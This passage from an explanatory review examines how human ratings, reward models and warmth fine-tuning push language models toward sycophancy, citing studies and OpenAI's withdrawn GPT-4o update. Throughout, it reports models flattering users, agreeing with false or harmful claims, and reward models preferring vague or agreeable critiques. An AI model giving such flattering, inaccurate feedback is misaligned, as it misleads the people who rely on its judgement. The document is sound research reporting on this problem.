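Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of that feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight. If the answers are equal on every feature, the sum is zero and the probability that A is preferred is 50%. The most influential features each raised this to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Because the terms are added together, an answer that agrees more with the user can lose to one that is more truthful and better supported.

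Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though an authoritative manner was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit the statistical model, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

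Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2's feedback became more dependent on the user's opinion during reinforcement learning. The tendency was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings are probably not the only cause. The tactful example critiques used in fine-tuning may be another.

### Agreement with users who are right

A preference for answers that match the user's beliefs is harmless when the beliefs are true. Sharma and colleagues did not separate true beliefs from false ones, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. They used 41,783 examples, drawn from three datasets, in which the user made at least one claim. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between answers from two models. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers choose between answers as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, a dataset for studying differences in values, people in five countries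 choose among four answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to place each answer on their seven-step scale from challenge to validation. They then took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
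| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters modestly favour agreement, though in Community Alignment the preference nearly disappears. It was often strong where agreement was correct. For accurate factual claims, the margin was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only answers that failed to correct a claim that needed correcting, the margins shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a sound claim, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. Part of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of unfounded criticism.

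By contrast, when Chatbot Arena users made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, such as that a negligent landlord deserves a string of fake reviews, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, much as an author judges feedback on a draft. That could explain the difference, but the datasets also contain different topics and models, so the comparison can't show whether it does.

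These margins describe raters' choices, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on them. The margins suggest that a dataset full of users who are right could still teach a model that agreeing is generally rewarded. The AI grader was also somewhat more likely than human judges to flag inappropriate agreement. It disagreed with a majority of the judges on 24 of 299 test items, and in all 24 it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not.

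### When the rater is another model

Using a language model as the rater removes the rater's pride, but the rubric, the written criteria it follows, may still favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values from a list of 3,602 as likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

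They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as the reward. Each value had two training runs, one with a rubric that emphasised it and one with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 points.

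A judge with a neutral rubric produced 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about two points over ordinary training. Supportiveness had the largest gap of any single value, at 5.98 points. Since the researchers had chosen the values to produce the effect, the result shows that training with kindly worded criteria can produce unwarranted agreement, but not how often it does. When they picked 20 values at random, some gaps were positive and some negative. A developer who wants supportive feedback could reduce the risk by defining "supportive" in the rubric as a matter of wording and scoring the objections separately.

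### Approval and better writing

Naveed and Fain tested how users respond to a less agreeable assistant. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the objective persona to evaluate claims on their merits, correct errors directly and hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. A soft-sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and a hard-sycophantic one never told users they were wrong. The baseline had no extra instructions.

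The personas all scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge. But after a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona was right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6%, the soft persona on 44.7% and the hard persona on 8.7%.

In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants discussed three policy questions with one of the personas. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective persona lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respecting their viewpoint, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored below both sycophantic personas on respect and satisfaction. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, a default model that was already quite agreeable.

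Participants may have given the objective persona low ratings because of its manner rather than its disagreement. Its instructions also told it to skip unnecessary praise, keep things brief and avoid softening corrections so much that they became unclear. Naveed and Fain point out that their design can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters for feedback because a developer can train a model to write like C if people only dislike the manner, but raters will reward A if they dislike the objection itself.

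The second study did involve feedback on work. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised each email after at least two rounds of comments from one persona. An AI grader scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which was which. The emails improved by an average of 0.34 points with the objective persona, 0.32 with the soft one, 0.29 with the baseline and 0.24 with the hard one. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the personas in the quality of the final drafts.

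The study did not report ratings of the assistant, so we don't know whether these writers liked the objective persona's feedback less. People who got it added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 9 for the baseline and 7 for the soft persona. A real difference in quality is also possible, since the estimate for the objective persona is compatible with an advantage over the baseline of up to 0.18 points, more than half the average improvement. Sycophancy had little chance to do harm in this task, because an email about headphones contains few claims that an agreeable critic could wrongly endorse, and the marking scheme mostly covered elaboration, language and politeness. A draft with one serious error of reasoning, like the café note, would be a harder test.

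### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

Developers also collect ratings from users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

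OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' response. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please people will do well in it.

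OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Timing matters a good deal for criticism because the café owner can press thumbs-up for feedback A as soon as it arrives, but the problem appears months later, when the owner has printed loyalty cards for a second café and sales haven't moved. By then nobody is rating the reply. OpenAI said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this would help only if users eventually discover the fault and connect it with the advice.

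The episode is good evidence that approval signals can push a deployed model towards flattery, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed in this case, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation preliminary.

### Whether a rating expresses a settled preference

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to express. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), draws on decades of survey research to question whether they always do. People asked for an opinion they don't have often give one to be cooperative, and may give a different one months later. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so the wording or the order of the options can change it. Two people may also hold steady preferences but understand the question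 differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

That last problem is serious for critiques. If one rater prefers A because it is encouraging and another prefers C because it is useful, the data records a disagreement about which reply is more helpful, even though they were judging different qualities. Asking them again would not reveal the problem, because each would repeat their first answer.

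Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies in two existing datasets were systematic. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. However, judgements of harm are unusually contentious, and removing raters for any reason would change the result of some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better, as is probably the case when they choose between B and an obviously false criticism. Raters are more likely to make up a preference on the spot when they choose between two pleasant replies that both miss the point.

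Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, which suggests that ratings are not just noise. Those who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight when they scored, but their general statements about which attributes mattered to them did not predict this. A rater's written reason for choosing C, such as "it explains why November is the wrong month", may likewise be more useful than a general statement that accuracy is important.

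### Ratings of feedback on work

Most preference data comes from ordinary questions and requests, so findings from it apply only roughly to feedback. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis, the category closest to feedback covers what users say about their own actions and outputs, including plans, decisions, and creative and intellectual work. When the user's claim was correct, preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by 15.1 points in HH-RLHF, 11.5 in Chatbot Arena and 3.1 in Community Alignment. When nobody could verify the claim, the margins were 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5.

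The café owner's claim is wrong, and there is little evidence about how raters treat answers to mistaken claims like it. Among raters in the United States who contributed to Community Alignment, the margin for mistaken claims about the user's own actions and outputs was 7.0 points, but this comes from 186 comparisons, too few to rule out chance. Even a large sample would show only how far raters reward agreement with what an author says about the work. It would not cover authors who say nothing about their work and still receive a critique that misses the main fault.

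People rating feedback might reward agreement less than these figures suggest, since they may have asked for criticism. When Chatbot Arena users were wrong but open to criticism, the preferred answer was slightly less agreeable, by 3.5 points, although the other two datasets showed no such reversal. The NeurIPS results suggest the opposite, since authors who had submitted their papers for review still gave much lower marks to reviewers who recommended rejection.

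Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't fix the pairs in which neither critique names the main fault. A developer could instead have raters look for the worst fault in the work before they see any feedback, or give them an expert's list of faults. A rater who had written "December is always busier" in the margin of the café note would see that two friendly replies had missed this, and could reject both.

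## How reward models overvalue length, vagueness and agreement

A reward model learns to predict raters' choices using any feature that the preferred answers tend to share. If raters mostly chose critiques that named the main fault, and those critiques also happened to be friendly and neatly laid out, then friendliness and layout predict the choices almost as well as naming the fault does, and they are much easier to detect. A reward model that relies on them will give a high score to feedback A, which is friendly and neat but never mentions the season.

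### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If x is the request and r(x, y) is the score of answer y, then

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the higher-scoring answer's chance rises as the gap widens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model scores A at 2.0, B at 1.5 and C at 2.8. C scores 0.8 higher than A, so the formula predicts that 69% of raters would choose C over A. A scores 0.5 higher than B, so 62% would choose A over B. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible.

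The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to all three scores would leave every prediction the same, so a score of 2.0 does not mean that A is any good. If all the critiques in a comparison miss the seasonal fault, one of them still gets the highest score.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different scoring rules can fit the same choices, however many choices developers collect. If the warm critiques in the data are nearly always the accurate ones, a rule that rewards warmth will make nearly the same predictions as one that rewards accuracy. The difference appears only when a model starts writing warm but inaccurate critiques.

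### How training uses the scores

The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy from simply switching to the highest-scoring answer. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the price of drifting and a standard measure called KL divergence gives its size. The best possible trade-off has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

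Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of writing an answer, π* is its probability after ideal training, and Z(x) is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result. A smaller β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the scores affect the new probabilities more.

Suppose the starting model replies to the café owner with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that β is 0.5. For A, the starting share times exp(2.0 / 0.5) is 27.3. The same calculation gives 6.0 for B and 54.1 for C. Dividing each number by their total, 87.4, gives new shares of 31% for A, 7% for B and 62% for C. The model now names the fault in 69% of its replies, up from 50%, and does so more kindly.

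Suppose the raters also liked warmth, and the reward model adds 1.0 to the two warm replies, A and C. The model almost stops giving B, but C gains about two-thirds of the share that B loses, so the model still names the fault in 67% of its replies. The result is very different if the raters disliked unwelcome news, and the reward model subtracts 1.0 from the two replies that contain it, B and C.

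| | A | B | C | Replies that name the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Original scores | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 69% |
| Bonus of 1.0 for warmth (A and C) | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67% |
| Penalty of 1.0 for bad news (B and C) | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 23% |

So rewarding warmth need not remove content, as long as the model can write a warm reply that has some. A penalty for bad news can remove it, even if the penalty isn't large. With a penalty of 0.4, C still has the highest score and its share more than doubles, to 45%. But B's share falls from 30% to 5%, and replies that name the fault become slightly less common than before training.

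Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for users who hold a false belief. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(r / β) than the correcting ones, weighting each answer by how often the starting model would write it. Because the exponential grows quickly, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, such gaps in reward were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift.

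Their formula for the size of the change contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, so a model that almost always corrects the user barely changes. If the starting model had written A only 2% of the time, with B and C in the same proportions as before, the bad-news penalty would raise A's share to about 6%. In the table, the same penalty raises it from 50% to 77%. A model that reliably objects to the comparison with November before this stage is therefore fairly well protected from a reward model that dislikes objections.

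If the model cannot find the fault, it never writes B or C, so their starting shares are zero and no reward can raise them. Training can only shift the model towards whichever version of A the reward model scores highest, perhaps the warmest or the most confident. A real model might have a tiny chance of raising the seasonal objection, but training reinforces only the answers the model actually writes, and it may never write that one. Even a perfect reward model would not help much, since it would have no good critique to reward.

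### Rewriting answers to expose a bias

The café scores are invented. It is hard to tell from ordinary answers which features a real reward model rewards, because longer answers often also contain more information. To separate these features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting.

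They did this for five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They define a vague answer as one that makes many general claims about a wide range of topics, while a specific answer explains one or two points in depth. Feedback A's advice to "consider whether other factors may have played a role" would fit their description of vagueness well.

Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature. All four were trained on Skywork, a large public collection of preference data, so they are not independent cases. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid crowd workers judged most features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions concerned research on language processing. They had the expertise to do so, but they also knew what they were looking for.

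Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, the percentage of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the exaggerated feature, and miscalibration, the percentage in which its preference conflicts with the human majority. Skew alone does not establish a fault, because people may like the feature too. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, and miscalibration for structure was only about 15%. For length, the reward models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time.

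On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed in over 50%, which is worse than chance. In one example, someone asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that describes particular methods, while the preference models chose one that covers objectives, data, evaluation and future directions but says little about any of them. Much machine feedback on drafts similarly comments on every aspect of the work without giving any detail on the aspect that matters.

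Some conflict with human judgments is unavoidable because people also disagree with each other. The study scored a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, so the lowest possible agreement was 67%. Raters reached 72% for length and 86% for vagueness. Their verdicts are therefore unreliable on length but fairly reliable on vagueness, the feature closest to a critique without content.

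### How a slight tilt becomes a strong preference

To find out where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one answer was a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. These preferences are modest, and some of the answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons.

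The researchers then calculated how strongly the amount of each feature in the rewritten pairs correlated with being preferred. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's preferences and −0.12 for people's. Overall, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features, while the reward model clearly favored them. A reward model can therefore favor a feature more strongly than the raters it learned from, or even have the opposite preference.

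Older work on length suggests how this happens. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and tracked the models' confidence on each example during training. On most examples, the models never became confident about which answer was better. They became confident mainly on examples where the preferred answer was longer, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer. Length is easy to learn and right slightly more often than not, so reward models rely on it when they can't work out the real reason for a choice. In the WebGPT dataset, always picking the longer answer would have matched human choices only 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between length and reward was 0.72.

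The same could easily happen with critiques. Raters chose C because it names the right fault, but a reward model can learn this only by checking the fault against the café note. It can more easily learn that they chose the reply with the compliment, because that only requires recognising a compliment.

### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with extra training data. They took pairs of answers that both lacked a feature such as vagueness or wordiness, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. Training a reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs gives it many examples in which the vague or wordy answer loses. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The results differed a lot between features.

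| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. For sycophancy and structure, the reward models had not preferred the exaggerated version more often than people did, so pushing them further away from it may have overcorrected.

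The drop for vagueness is encouraging for developers who want better critiques, because it suggests that a reward model can learn to mark down generalities from about 1,000 examples. But the counterexamples teach the model only to prefer specific answers to vague ones. A critique that tells the café owner to replace "customers" with "guests" in the second line would pass, even though it leaves the comparison with November in place. Counterexamples can teach a model to prefer specific critiques more easily than critiques that address the most important problem, because GPT-4o can make any answer vaguer without knowing what is wrong with the work.

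### Length, a bias that has partly reversed

In 2023, length was the best-documented bias in reward models. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning, and on WebGPT the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, the improvement in reward was 2% of the total gain, so nearly all of the gain had come from writing more. On a dataset of technical questions, about half of the gain remained in the same comparison.

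They then replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the real reward model. The simulated raters were language models and may have favoured length, so the comparison probably overstates how well the rule worked. Even so, it shows that most of the apparent progress did not require a reward model that could recognise a good answer.

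Developers have since worked hard to remove this bias, and the best reward models no longer show it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art, on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to more than twice that length. The older model favoured padding, but several of the newer ones penalised it and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

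A long critique therefore no longer guarantees a higher score, and a critic that explains its objection at length may even score lower. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists smaller surface features that can still affect scores, including bold text, the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". The exclamation mark in "Thank you for sharing this!" could thus affect a critique's score.

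### Hedged criticism and mistaken users

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score expressions of doubt by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five reward models also scored wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they were hedged, although a hedged wrong answer does less harm.

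Human critics often hedge, so two stages of training may push a model in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on teachers' comments teaches it to write hedges such as "this may be partly the season", but the reward model then gives higher scores to criticism that sounds certain. Losing a hedge does harm when the teacher was unsure, because the author needs it to judge how far to trust the criticism.

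In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the sycophantic answers show agreement mostly through delivery. They validate the user's view and echo the user's language, with phrases such as "your insightful question". The reward models chose these answers about as often as people did, although they disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. Three language models acting as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with a language model to avoid flattery could therefore end up with more of it. Writing a rubric that favours supportiveness could have the same effect.

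Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user in content. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues, they kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. The older model did worst, at 63%, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

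They tried to repair these biases by editing the reward models' internal calculations. For hedging, they compared the average internal activity for hedged and direct answers to find a direction that corresponds to hedging, then removed that direction before the model computed its score. This worked quite well for hedging and length. It did not work for agreement, because anything that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. This would be expected if users are often right, because agreement would then help predict whether an answer is correct.

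The café owner's note contains a mistaken claim of this kind. A reply that accepts the 20% figure agrees with the user, and the reward model can't distinguish this from useful agreement unless it detects that the claim is wrong.

### The Starling reward model

Some reward models discourage flattery. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, repeated Sharma and colleagues' test in which a user asks for comments on a poem and says they like or dislike it. Their "positivity gap" is how much more often the comments became positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

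They used a simpler method, best-of-N, instead of training a policy. OpenChat-3.5 wrote N comments on the same poem, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raising N, like lowering β, gives the scores more influence over the result. As N rose towards 32, the positivity gap widened with the reward model UltraRM, in line with Sharma and colleagues' findings, but clearly narrowed with another, Starling-RM.

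UltraRM was trained on a mixture of human and machine-made preferences, and Starling-RM only on machine-made ones. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may therefore not have picked up the human preference for agreement, though they note that the language model used to make its training data was itself somewhat sycophantic. They also suggest that Starling-RM, the smaller model, may not have been capable enough to learn to favour sycophantic answers. Because the two reward models differ in both size and data, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. The Starling-RM test also used only 100 poems.

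Starling-LM was sycophantic even though its developers had trained it with Starling-RM, a reward model that mildly discourages flattery. Its comments became more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it. OpenChat-3.5, the model it started from, was almost as sycophantic. Training with a reward model that mildly discourages flattery does not necessarily remove sycophancy that a model already has.

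Papadatos and Freedman then trained a small detector to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted a penalty from each comment's reward in proportion to the sycophancy detected. With this penalty, the positivity gap narrowed with UltraRM too, and narrowed faster with Starling-RM. Their test measures only how positive the comments are, so a model could pass it by giving everyone the same bland remarks, whether the poem was good or bad.

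### What happens when developers correct one bias

Lamparth and colleagues studied that kind of side effect with a length penalty. They trained Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning against one of the stronger public reward models. They subtracted points for each token in the answer, using three penalty settings, one of which was zero, and ran each setting four times. They then tested the trained models on general-knowledge questions, asking for an answer and how likely it was to be right.

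| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the replies, but the model also gave more wrong answers to open questions and expressed higher confidence in them. Its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The model trained without a penalty stayed about as accurate and confident as it had been at the start, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. Sycophancy did not change significantly in a separate test where the user challenged the model's answers.

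Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to the length penalty, which discourages hedges because they add words, and to the reward model's existing preference for answers that sound confident. They did not directly test whether the reward model drove the change this way. They also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the drop in accuracy varied a lot between runs. The experiment shows that substitution can happen in ordinary training, but it doesn't measure how often.

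Developers usually check a correction by having the reward model score a fixed set of answers written by people or other models. The test can confirm that length no longer affects the scores of those answers. But it can easily miss the problem, because the policy responds to the corrected reward by writing new answers, which may be more confident than any in the test set.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on such a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a helpful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. They consider several starting models trained against the same corrected reward model. In one model, longer answers tend to be worse, perhaps because of padding, so removing the reward for length improves its answers. In another, longer answers tend to be better, perhaps because they contain explanations,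 so the same correction makes its answers worse. The fixed test gives the same result in both cases because it contains neither model's answers. The proof assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model, as they do in most public benchmarks.

Fein and colleagues also found that a published method for removing length bias cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a collection of answers to different requests. But a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same request, and there the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Their own method, which edits the reward model's internal activity, reduced the correlation within requests for all five reward models, and four of the five then selected better answers than before.

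With the three café replies, a length penalty would help, because A, which misses the fault, is the longest at 64 words, compared with 39 for C and 10 for B. But a model in training could also write "Great idea, and a lovely clear figure!", which has seven words and no content. Agreement can be brief because it needs no explanation. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to forum posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than replies that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and their own length penalty did not make the model more sycophantic, but the finding is a reason to check for flattery after penalising length.

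They advise training a policy against the corrected reward model, or at least using the reward model to choose among the policy's answers, and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough of this evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. For a critic, the measure of quality would have to include how often its critiques name a fault that the developers already know is there, because a reward model that no longer overvalues length, vagueness and flattery could still train a policy to write short, precise and candid remarks about the wrong problem.

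## Whether a warmer tone weakens the judgement

Developers often want a friendly assistant, and writers usually prefer a friendly critic, but training a model to be warmer might damage the content of its criticism. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty was aimed at delivery, yet it made answers less accurate as well as shorter. Feedback C shows that warm feedback can still be critical. But if the people whose writing a model learned from agreed more when they were being kind, making the model kinder could also make it agree more.

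### Training on warmer answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this by fine-tuning models on friendlier versions of ordinary answers. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply. They told GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, to validate the user's feelings and to offer reassurance, but to preserve all factual details and core content. The full instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). To check that GPT-4o had preserved the content, the researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals.

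The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely a text is after a phrase such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". All five models became warmer on this measure, and human raters agreed that they were warmer.

The original and warm models then answered questions with known answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test.

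| Test | Subject | Average rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that warmth training made a wrong answer 7.43 percentage points more likely. Their abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each test was below 10 points.

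The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user showed admiration or deference towards the model, it narrowed to 5.24. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the paper's illustration, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

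These conditions resemble a request for feedback more than a plain trivia question does, because the café owner's note also states a wrong belief and many authors are anxious about their drafts. But errors also rose on plain questions, where the user had expressed no belief or emotion, and deference to the user can't easily explain that part of the increase.

### Other explanations for the errors

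Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the tone of its training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore gave the models two standard tests, one of broad knowledge and one of school mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

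The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies were slightly less accurate. But adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be concise, direct and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. Fine-tuning on rewritten replies is therefore not enough to cause the damage seen in the warm models. But the cold and warm replies differed in more than warmth, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to deliver information efficiently in the cold version, which might itself improve accuracy.

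Instructing models to be warm, without training them to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When the user stated a wrong belief, the instructions raised Qwen-32b's error rate by up to 14 percentage points and Llama-70b's by up to 12.

The warm models kept their general ability, but the tests of that ability didn't include the questions they got wrong. The tests therefore can't show whether the warm models could still have answered those questions correctly.

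All five models date from 2024, and developers may now train for warmth and accuracy together. The choice of training examples probably matters too. Most of the rewritten replies answered ordinary requests, so they would have contained little friendly disagreement for the models to copy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of disagreement that is "warm but honest", such as responses from skilled therapists. Feedback C would be such an example for critiques.

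### Friendlier wording with the same verdict

Isley and colleagues separate the two things that warmth training may have changed together, receptive wording and deference to the user. With invented replies to the café owner in place of their poem example, the four combinations look like this:

| | Keeps its judgement | Defers to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Receptive** | "I can see why you credit the card, but sales rise every December." | "I can see why you credit the card, and I agree that it worked." |
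| **Dismissive** | "The card proves nothing. Sales rise every December." | "Yes, the card worked." |

A measure of harmful sycophancy should distinguish the left column from the right. Isley and colleagues show that several popular measures instead distinguish the top row from the bottom. They used 2,000 of the forum posts about quarrels, all ones where the top commenter said the poster was in the wrong. An AI judge checked whether each reply validated the poster's feelings, presented advice as optional, accepted the poster's framing of the problem and sounded more positive than another reply. The last check comes from Sharma and colleagues' feedback test. The sycophancy score is the sum of the four checks.

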